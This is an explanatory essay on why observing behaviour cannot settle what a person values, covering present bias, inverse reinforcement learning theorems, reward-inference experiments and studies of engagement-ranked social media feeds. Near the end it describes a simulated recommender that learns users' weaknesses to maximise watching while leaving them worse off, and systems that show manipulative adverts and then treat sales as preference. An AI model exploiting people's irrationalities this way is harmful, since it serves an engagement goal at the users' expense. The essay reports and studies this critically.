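| Tom | 2.5 | 0.8 | 73% | 60% | +0.5 |
| The learner's assumption | 2 | 1 | 73% | 73% | +1 |

Ruth now mostly chooses not to smoke, while Tom still mostly chooses to. Carelessness alone could not explain Ruth's result, because choosing less reliably would move her chance of smoking towards 50% but not below it.

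The test is less informative about how much Ruth dislikes her habit. If a cigarette gave her pleasure of 2 and harm of 10, and she weighted later events by only 0.1, she would still smoke 73% of the time when choosing now and 31% when choosing in advance, just as before. But she would value the cigarette at −8 rather than −2. To tell which value is right, an observer needs an independent measure of the pleasure or of her bias.

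The test also assumes that the earlier choice expresses her values. Beshears and colleagues give a similar example of an investment that costs 4 when made and brings 6 later, for someone who gives all later events half weight. The investment is worth $+1$ to her in advance and $-1$ when it is time to make it. They conclude that she has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and that choosing between them requires a further assumption about what is good for her. For smoking, the earlier choice probably does express her values. But someone who plans every Saturday to catch up on work, and every Saturday sees her friends instead, may have made the mistake when she planned.

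Comparing what a person chooses ahead of time with what she chooses in the moment works as a test only if nothing else has changed in between. If Ruth decides on Monday not to smoke and then has a terrible day at work on Tuesday, she may want a cigarette for a reason she did not have before. The test would also miss her mistake if she wrongly believed that smoking was harmless, because she would choose to smoke both ahead of time and in the moment.

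These conditions assume that Ruth has a preference about smoking that does not depend on when or how someone offers her the choice. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, welfare economists once relied on an assumption of this kind, but behavioural research has since found that people's choices vary systematically with features of the situation that seem irrelevant to their welfare. If Ruth has no preference that is independent of context, the observer has no particular reason to trust the choice she makes a day ahead over her choices in other contexts.

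Most people never face a choice that would reveal their plans in advance. As Beshears and colleagues note, a diner could easily tell an economist four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, but she rarely does anything at that point that would show it. Commitment contracts, in which people agree to lose money if they break a resolution, are one exception.

### Inferring values and biases together

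Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that accounts for present bias and false beliefs. It still assumes noisy choices, but the person may also be wrong about the world and may reduce the weight of an event $d$ steps away to $1/(1 + kd)$, where $k$ measures how strongly she discounts. The learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given what the person did.

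The examples take place on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth walks to the café by a longer route that avoids that doughnut shop. Alice is *naive*: when she plans, she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth is *sophisticated*: she plans around her own weakness. From Alice's path, the learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off for it, but not by much, or she would have walked on. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have taken the longer route because she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

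The learner then observes one person make three trips, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café. A learner that doesn't account for present bias would conclude that she prefers doughnuts and treat the café trip as noise. The learner that does account for it assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because her doughnut trips are consistent with giving in to temptation and her café trip with trying to avoid it.

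Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people two trips that suggested a liking for the café, followed by Alice's or Beth's path, and asked them to rate several explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for people and the model, but false beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation in both. Finally, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of their answers favoured the café.

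The last result had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be half. It still suggests that people don't just count visits, since a simple count would favour the doughnuts. But it measures agreement with human judges rather than accuracy. The person on the map was invented, so she had no real preferences for the model or the judges to get right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. The researchers also chose which biases the learner could consider, and decided that the undiscounted preference was the one to look for. Beshears and colleagues describe the same two-part structure in economics, where a researcher uses data to fit a model of behaviour and then adds axioms, which the data don't inform, about which parts of the model count as preferences worth respecting.

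Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examined how much a learner could ever infer about an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, the effort of a session $-16$, and the later benefit $30$. If events $t$ steps away are weighted by $1/(1 + t)$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the outset. Once the person is at the gym door, going in is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$. A person who sticks to her original plan joins and exercises, a naive one joins but goes home without exercising, and a sophisticated one never joins because she knows she wouldn't go in. All three have the same reward function, but the sophisticated one behaves just like someone with no interest in fitness.

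They went on to prove that in almost any setting where a person's decisions end after a limited number of steps, a learner can't infer her rewards from her behaviour precisely enough to determine what she would do without the inconsistency, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how she discounts. For example, suppose the learner knows that Ruth gives later events a weight of 0.4. A pleasure of 3 with a later harm of 5 gives a pull of 1, but so does a pleasure of 1 with no harm, and in that case she should carry on smoking. Changing the setting, as the day-ahead choice does, can still provide more information, though a more general theorem applies when the learner doesn't know the person's biases in advance.

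### Whether the rest is just talk

A sceptic might say that Ruth's smoking shows what she really values, whatever she says about quitting. Economists have traditionally ignored what people say about their preferences on roughly these grounds: behaviour has real consequences, and talk usually has few.

The sceptic is right about many of the values people profess. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said that they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none of them did. Telling a surveyor that you care about the future is easy and makes a good impression. The sceptic's case is strongest when nothing prevents people from acting on the value they profess. It is reasonable to doubt someone who says that her friends matter more to her than anything but hasn't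 phoned one for a year, even though she has the time and enjoys it when they phone her.

The sceptic has more trouble explaining the retirement plans. Automatic enrolment raised membership by between 50 and 67 percentage points, probably because many employees hadn't got round to joining. If actions show real values, a change to a form must instead have changed half the workforce's attitude to old age.

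People's actions also conflict with one another. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit. That might only be what smokers think they ought to say, but 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit, which is an action, and an unpleasant one for a smoker. If Ruth signs a contract under which she loses 500 euros for smoking, the sceptic has to explain why she would risk money to stop herself doing something supposedly worth $+1$ to her.

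Beshears and colleagues don't think anyone should take self-reports at face value. They think a good model of a person should explain both what she does and what she says, since she has reasons for both, and people act, as well as speak, to impress others. Self-reports can even help identify misleading choices. In one experiment, people who picked index funds with high fees were less confident than those who picked funds with low fees, so asking them how sure they were would have given a learner some warning.

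The sceptic could reply that "value" just means whatever governs someone's behaviour. Ruth then values smoking by definition, much as Sen's egoists and altruists all maximise their own utility by definition. But an assistant built on this definition would keep buying her cigarettes, when she would still want one that helped her quit.

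## Why more observation does not settle what someone values

Having them choose a day ahead distinguished Ruth from Tom only because the observer already suspected present bias and knew how to test for it. An observer without that suspicion would have learned only that Ruth smokes less when she decides early. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this point much more generally. Even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, the person's behaviour would be compatible with any values at all.

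### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. One is her reward function, $R$, which scores every action in every situation by her own lights. The other is her *planner*, $p$, which is whatever turns those scores into behaviour, including her intelligence, her habits and her biases. The planner takes in a reward function and puts out a *policy*, $\pi$, a complete list of what she does in each situation:

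$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy, which depends on both what a person values and how they act on those values. Inferring the values from the policy is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out the first without knowing the second. Inverse reinforcement learning in effect supplies the second number by assuming that people are rational, or noisily so.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so nobody can tell from perfectly rational behaviour whether a person's rewards are large or small. This does no harm because her ranking stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain, because it concerns people who may not be rational. They also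 give the observer the person's whole policy at the start, so he can predict everything she does and has nothing left to learn by watching.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ for every reward function. This planner describes someone who would behave as she does now no matter what she wanted.

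### Anna's heating, with every possibility counted

Suppose Anna makes only one kind of decision, whether to turn the heating up on a cold evening or leave it alone. The observer considers two reward functions. Under "comfort", turning it up is worth $+1$ and leaving it alone is worth $-1$. Under "thrift", these values are reversed. A planner specifies what she does under each reward function, so there are four possible planners.

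| Planner | If she wants comfort | If she wants thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Turns it up | Leaves it |
| Anti-rational | Leaves it | Turns it up |
| Always up | Turns it up | Turns it up |
| Always leave | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Four planners and two reward functions make eight pairs, and four of these fit what Anna does when she turns the heating up. In two of the four she wants comfort, and is either rational or someone who always turns it up. In the other two she wants thrift, and is either anti-rational or someone who always turns it up. An observer who starts by treating all eight pairs as equally likely gives comfort a probability of 50% before he sees anything, and he still gives it 50% after watching her do this once or on a hundred more evenings.

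Now suppose he starts out 90% sure that Anna is rational, and gives 2% to the anti-rational planner and 4% to each of the fixed habits. The same observation raises the probability of comfort from 50% to 94%. He learns this much from one evening only because he already assumed that Anna was probably rational, and he did not get that assumption from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise.

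An assistant that acts without such a premise can have high *regret*, which is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. If the assistant sets Anna's heating itself and guesses wrong, it gets $-1$ where it could have had $+1$, a regret of 2, which is the maximum here. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 on either reward function, and no other strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

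### Why simpler explanations do not help

Nobody seriously thinks that Anna might be anti-rational. Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest theory does not settle what someone values. The result depends on three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour.

One explanation of Anna's behaviour is that she is indifferent to everything. Every outcome is worth 0 to her, and her planner is just the list of what she does. A second is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does, so the action on the list earns her 1 point and anything else earns 0. A third is that she is perfectly anti-rational. She loses 1 point for the action on the list, and she always picks whatever scores lowest.

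Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a pair fitting Anna's behaviour can also produce the behaviour with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a program that produces the behaviour can also produce any of the three absurd pairs with a few more lines. To make her perfectly rational, for example, it only needs a rule that checks whether an action is the one on the list. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits her behaviour can be.

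A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. For any planner $p$, define a negative planner $-p$ that does with a reward function whatever $p$ would do with the opposite one. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

because the two minus signs cancel. If a sensible account of Anna is that she likes warmth and pursues it fairly well, apart from forgetting to set the timer, there is another account on which she hates warmth and is spectacularly bad at avoiding it. The second account needs only a few extra symbols. In a programming language built around minimising instead of maximising, it might even be the shorter one, and a choice of programming language is a poor basis for deciding whether Anna likes to be warm.

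Both results have proofs that assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can briefly express steps such as "apply the planner" or "reverse the sign". Some such condition is necessary because anyone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account. How to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't favour the sensible account either. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this, and it needs an extra assumption for two of the absurd pairs.

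They also hold that the sensible account is *more* complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would actively count against it. This is a conjecture. They can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account, and a definition would come close to solving the whole problem. They offer three informal arguments:

- A sensible account has to state how large each of a person's mistakes is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, since on two of them she never makes a mistake and on the third she makes the same one at every step.
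- People disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument. An account of Anna's mistakes would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it as well as about Anna.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes for a very long time without finding one.

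The arguments are suggestive, but the first shows only that the sensible account is complicated, and Anna's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain produces behaviour by something like wanting things and working out how to get them, the shortest program for her behaviour might include the sensible account, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. So the conjecture could be false, but that would matter less than it might seem, because the account with the signs reversed would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

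All of these accounts predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wanted to forecast Anna's heating bill could use any of them. The choice between them matters for an assistant designed to improve on her decisions, because it will keep the reward function and replace her planner with a better one. If that reward function is reversed, the assistant will make her house as cold as it can.

### A hand of poker

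Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with an example from poker. Alice holds two kings. The cards on the table, which both players can use, are a seven, two tens, a queen and another king, so she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins the money.

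Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money, have worked out the odds from the cards, and expect to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In that case, she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens, and she calls because she expects to lose. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice is rational on both accounts, which otherwise differ only in how she estimates Bob's cards.

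Alice's reasoning would show which account is right. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Both programs output "call" for this hand, but anyone who read them would know at once what Alice wanted.

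However, someone reading the programs relies on their labels, assuming that the quantity called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain, so an observer would have to establish what each part represents before reading her reasoning there.

Most people would watch Alice play another hand to find out what she wants, perhaps one in which she has seen Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will win, she probably wants the money. This is a good test, but it already assumes something about her planner, namely that she can tell a winning hand from a losing one and acts accordingly. She could also say what she wants, but an observer who knew her whole policy would already know what she would say.

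### How people read each other

People routinely infer what others want, and they often agree. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a walker's detour around a doughnut shop, the explanations were similar. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* are premises about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

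Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of assumptions a system could use to infer values. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. This seems too obvious to state, so programmers may build in such assumptions without noticing. Other assumptions specify how to resolve conflicts within a person, for instance by giving her moral values priority over her tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

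This seems to be the right reply to the counterexample, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct. People who share a culture may share its mistakes, and the differences between American and Indian explanations suggest that some of the assumptions are local. A system that learned these assumptions from people would inherit both problems. But its errors would at least be roughly those of a human observer, which are usually less serious than concluding that Anna hates being warm.

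The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar view in 2015, without the theorem, in an essay called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He judged that researchers had made very little headway on the general case.

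Christiano argues that machine learning normally rewards accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates her. He calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair", but data on her behaviour cannot show whether that model is right, because mistakes and deliberate choices are both part of what she does. A scientist who asked what the human brain is optimising might well conclude that it is reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise for them. Simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

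### Learning the planner from data

We can make some assumptions about how people plan without assuming that they are rational. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a machine could learn someone's planner from data with the help of such weaker assumptions.

They use the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate work in this way, but a learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell this mistake apart from a wish to finish even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes her behaviour to giving too much weight to the present, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

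Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This rules out some odd planners but not the reversed one, since someone could be consistently anti-rational. So they also assume either that the person is close to rational, or that the learner already knows what she wants in some tasks and can study her planning there.

They tested both on simulated agents moving around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged risks. Half of them also made some random errors in their choices. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it planned perfectly for the reward function it had inferred. These were the averages across all the agents:

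| What the learner does about the planner | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns it, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns it with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The learner without a starting point recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, yet it was better at predicting what they would do. On new grids with the same rewards, it predicted the rational agent's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a rational planner. Choosing between the two by their predictions would therefore have favoured the learner that was worse at inferring what the agents wanted.

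The experiment also showed that learning the planner introduced error, because the neural network that stood in for the planner was only approximate. When the agent was rational, a learner with an exact model of its planning recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned versions recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility, at least with the methods they had. They also acknowledge that their agents were simulated, and that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

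A person's bias can help a learner infer what she values, provided that the learner knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the learner can't tell from her move which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one it is.

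### How wrong a model can be

Any real system's model of human planning will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether a system with a nearly correct model can infer values nearly correctly.

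Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner which assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates some. The second learner will still identify the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if her errors do not follow the usual formula. Ruth fails this condition, because she smokes 73% of the time although not smoking is better by her own values. The guarantee also covers only the best course of action. If the learner must rank the alternatives correctly as well, its assumption can be wrong only in the value of $\beta$, the reliability of the person's choices.

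In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the same researchers, Skalse and Abate (2024), examined how large the errors can get. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action alike, to 1. They proved that for the standard noisy models, even a tiny discrepancy between predicted and observed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

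Suppose one option is better than another by 0.01 and $\beta$ is 1. A noisily rational person then picks it 50.25% of the time. If it is worse by 0.01, she picks it 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions are opposites, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point, and a small flaw in the model could account for that. Inferring the wrong reward function could matter a great deal to her, because the formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. The same percentages would result whether she hardly cares which option she gets or cares a great deal but chooses very unreliably.

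Skalse and Abate also proved that if the learner is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Suppose a householder values a euro next year at 90 cents today. She can pay 900 euros now for insulation that will save her 1,000 euros next year, so she is indifferent between buying it and not. A learner that uses 91 cents instead of 90 will value the saving at 910 euros, 10 more than the insulation costs. To explain her indifference, it has to infer that she dislikes having insulation. If the sums were a thousand times larger, the inferred dislike would be too, even though the learner's estimate of her discount would still be off by only one cent. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than that.

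The same holds for an error about how the world responds to people's actions, as when an assistant assumes that turning up a thermostat warms a house faster. These theorems concern the worst case. They show that some reward functions lead to large errors, not that most do. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid the problem if it could rule out such reward functions in advance. That would require certainty that the true one was not among them. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan confirmed that a wrong model can produce large errors, but also found that the errors can shrink as the model improves. So a better model of human psychology probably helps, though this is not guaranteed.

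### Learning from labelled examples

Another approach uses no model of planning. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, so that it learns to infer the reward function directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data, and under standard technical assumptions, this method infers the reward function as well as the behaviour allows.

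The method works even when the behaviour doesn't look like an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm was supposed to carry an object to a target, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the target without picking anything up. The network learned to infer rewards from these gestures, and a robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the demonstrator ended no closer to the target than they started. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators consistently headed for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. Given labelled examples, the network could learn to correct for this too. On the test used by Shah and colleagues, it also did at least as well as their method that learns from known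 rewards.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because the labels add information that behaviour does not contain. In these experiments, the labels came from the simulator, whose rewards programmers had written, and each of the 1,280 tasks had up to 10,000 labelled situations. There are no such labels for Ruth, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe getting labels in other ways, for example from people's stated preferences or facial expressions, as an important open problem. If the labels come from Ruth's own judgements or other people's, the method relies on those judgements being right about what she values. It also requires people to behave in the same kind of way in use as in training, so a network trained on people at leisure might misread them under stress.

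Gorman and Armstrong similarly say that a machine cannot learn human values "unsupervised", from raw behaviour alone. The learning must be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labels.

### What a system can do with people's weaknesses

A system that can separate what people want from the mistakes they make can also exploit those mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a small simulation. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, with the sole goal of getting her to watch to the end. Each video has five features that relate to her preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that play on her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The more closely a video matches her tastes and her weaknesses, the more likely she is to finish it, but she benefits only from the match with her tastes. Watching a poorly matched video leaves her worse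 off, because she could have spent the time on something better.

A recommender with full information about a user got her to finish about 77% of its videos, but left her about 2.4 points a day worse off than if she had done something else. One that chose the video she would like best got her to finish only 46%, but left her about 3 points better off. A third started with information only about her preferences. Its first videos suited her relatively well, but its choices became worse for her as it learned her weaknesses. A fourth, which started with information only about her weaknesses, did the most harm at the start and improved as it learned what she liked.

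Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. Their simulation gives this conclusion only limited support, because they chose the formulas, including the one that makes exploiting a weakness worthless to the user, and because the harm depends on the recommender's goal as well as its knowledge. A recommender that knew all of a user's weaknesses but aimed to benefit her could avoid them. Still, the warning applies to much of the research on learning biases, since a system needs the same knowledge of Ruth's present bias to help her quit smoking as to sell her cigarettes.

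Exploiting people also makes their behaviour less reliable evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people really like the product. The same sales could occur if the adverts overrode what the buyers wanted, and a system whose reward depends on sales has no incentive to distinguish the two explanations.

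## What social media feeds show about learning from behaviour

Social media companies have been learning from the behaviour of billions of people in this way for years. A ranking algorithm selects posts for each user, mostly by predicting her *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies and time spent. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe such algorithms as optimising for revealed preferences, because the algorithms treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

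Samuelson's shopper revealed more about her preferences than someone scrolling through a feed does, because she had a budget and buying one bundle meant giving up another. Someone scrolling spends only her time and can't see the posts that the algorithm left out, so lingering on a photo of a car crash is barely a choice. But feeds give researchers a big advantage, because they can compare what people do when they see a post with what they say about it.

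### A bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who notices that she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl. He might be right, but she might also be hoping he will move the bowl away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could be more confident that she wanted a refill.

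Like the host, the platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only what they do. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from pursuing advertising money.

Each user consists of two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts to the post in front of it. *System 2* looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app and when to leave, if system 1 lets it. Three numbers describe the content:

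- $v$ is the average value to system 2 of a post that it still wants to read.
- $q$ is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Every post also costs the user 1, the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with the time.

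A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants to read. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, each with a net benefit of $v - 1$. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when a post fails to appeal to system 1. This adds $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, which cost her time and give her nothing. The average length of a session, $T$, and its average benefit to her, $S$, are therefore

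$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The same term, $p/(1-p)$, lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. System 2 foresees this and doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose a post is worth 2 to Anna while she still wants to read, and after each post there is an 80% chance she wants another. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

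| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per session | Benefit to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform records only the number of posts she views. If her sessions grow from 5 posts to 8, that could mean her benefit has risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, her sessions get longer until she gets no benefit from them, and then she abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. A platform that used session length to measure happiness would therefore rate her among its happiest users just before she left.

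Moreish content can also be good. Suppose that for Anna the value of a post rises with its moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$. As $p$ increases, her benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at $p = 0.55$, then falls to zero at about $p = 0.9$. Her sessions get longer throughout, up to about 14.5 posts, so the platform cannot tell from their length when to stop making posts more moreish.

These are all benefits to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences, but acknowledge that she could instead be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences. Their stipulation is a normative assumption that session data could not confirm, though it is easy to accept for crisps.

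In the model, the decision to open the app does come from system 2 alone, like Ruth's decision the evening before about whether to have cigarettes in the house. But Anna opens the app whenever she expects any benefit, so her visits show that a session is worth more than nothing to her, but not whether it is worth 2 or 8. They show even this only because the model assumes she is sophisticated, like Beth with the doughnuts, whereas a naive user could keep coming back even if the sessions made her worse off.

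### What Twitter users said they wanted

The obvious remedy is to ask people. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

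An algorithmic feed may be full of angry posts because the user chose to follow angry people. Comparing it with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow accounts for that choice only partly, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally differ), and by 0.75 among political tweets alone. They also expressed more hostility, by 0.24, towards the political side the author was attacking, whether that was the reader's own side or the opposing one. Readers said that they felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, and worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers did report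 feeling slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So time spent and stated preference agreed weakly for most content but conflicted for political content.

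Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and its tweets left users happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by users' answers could therefore create an echo chamber.

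When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably and readers did not see more of their own side. The researchers also had only twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Still, readers did see more of their own side without the tie-breaking, which is some evidence against the view that tribalism is an impulse that reflection would remove. Earlier research on Facebook had found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political parties, and they suggest that people may favour their own party deliberately.

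### Likes, reposts and replies

A person's answer to a question about a single tweet may not reflect their values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead measured the values of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. An AI model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers could then check whether X's algorithm, when choosing among posts from accounts a user follows, favoured those that expressed the user's strongest values.

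They report rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from the accounts that people followed correlated with their own at 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated with their own at −0.15. People had, on average, chosen to follow accounts that suited their values, and the algorithm then picked out the posts that suited them less. The negative correlation is weak, and it differed by party, as did the correlations for users' own actions:

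| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for amplified posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). So the finding that X's feed ran against its users' values is fairly secure only for Democrats.

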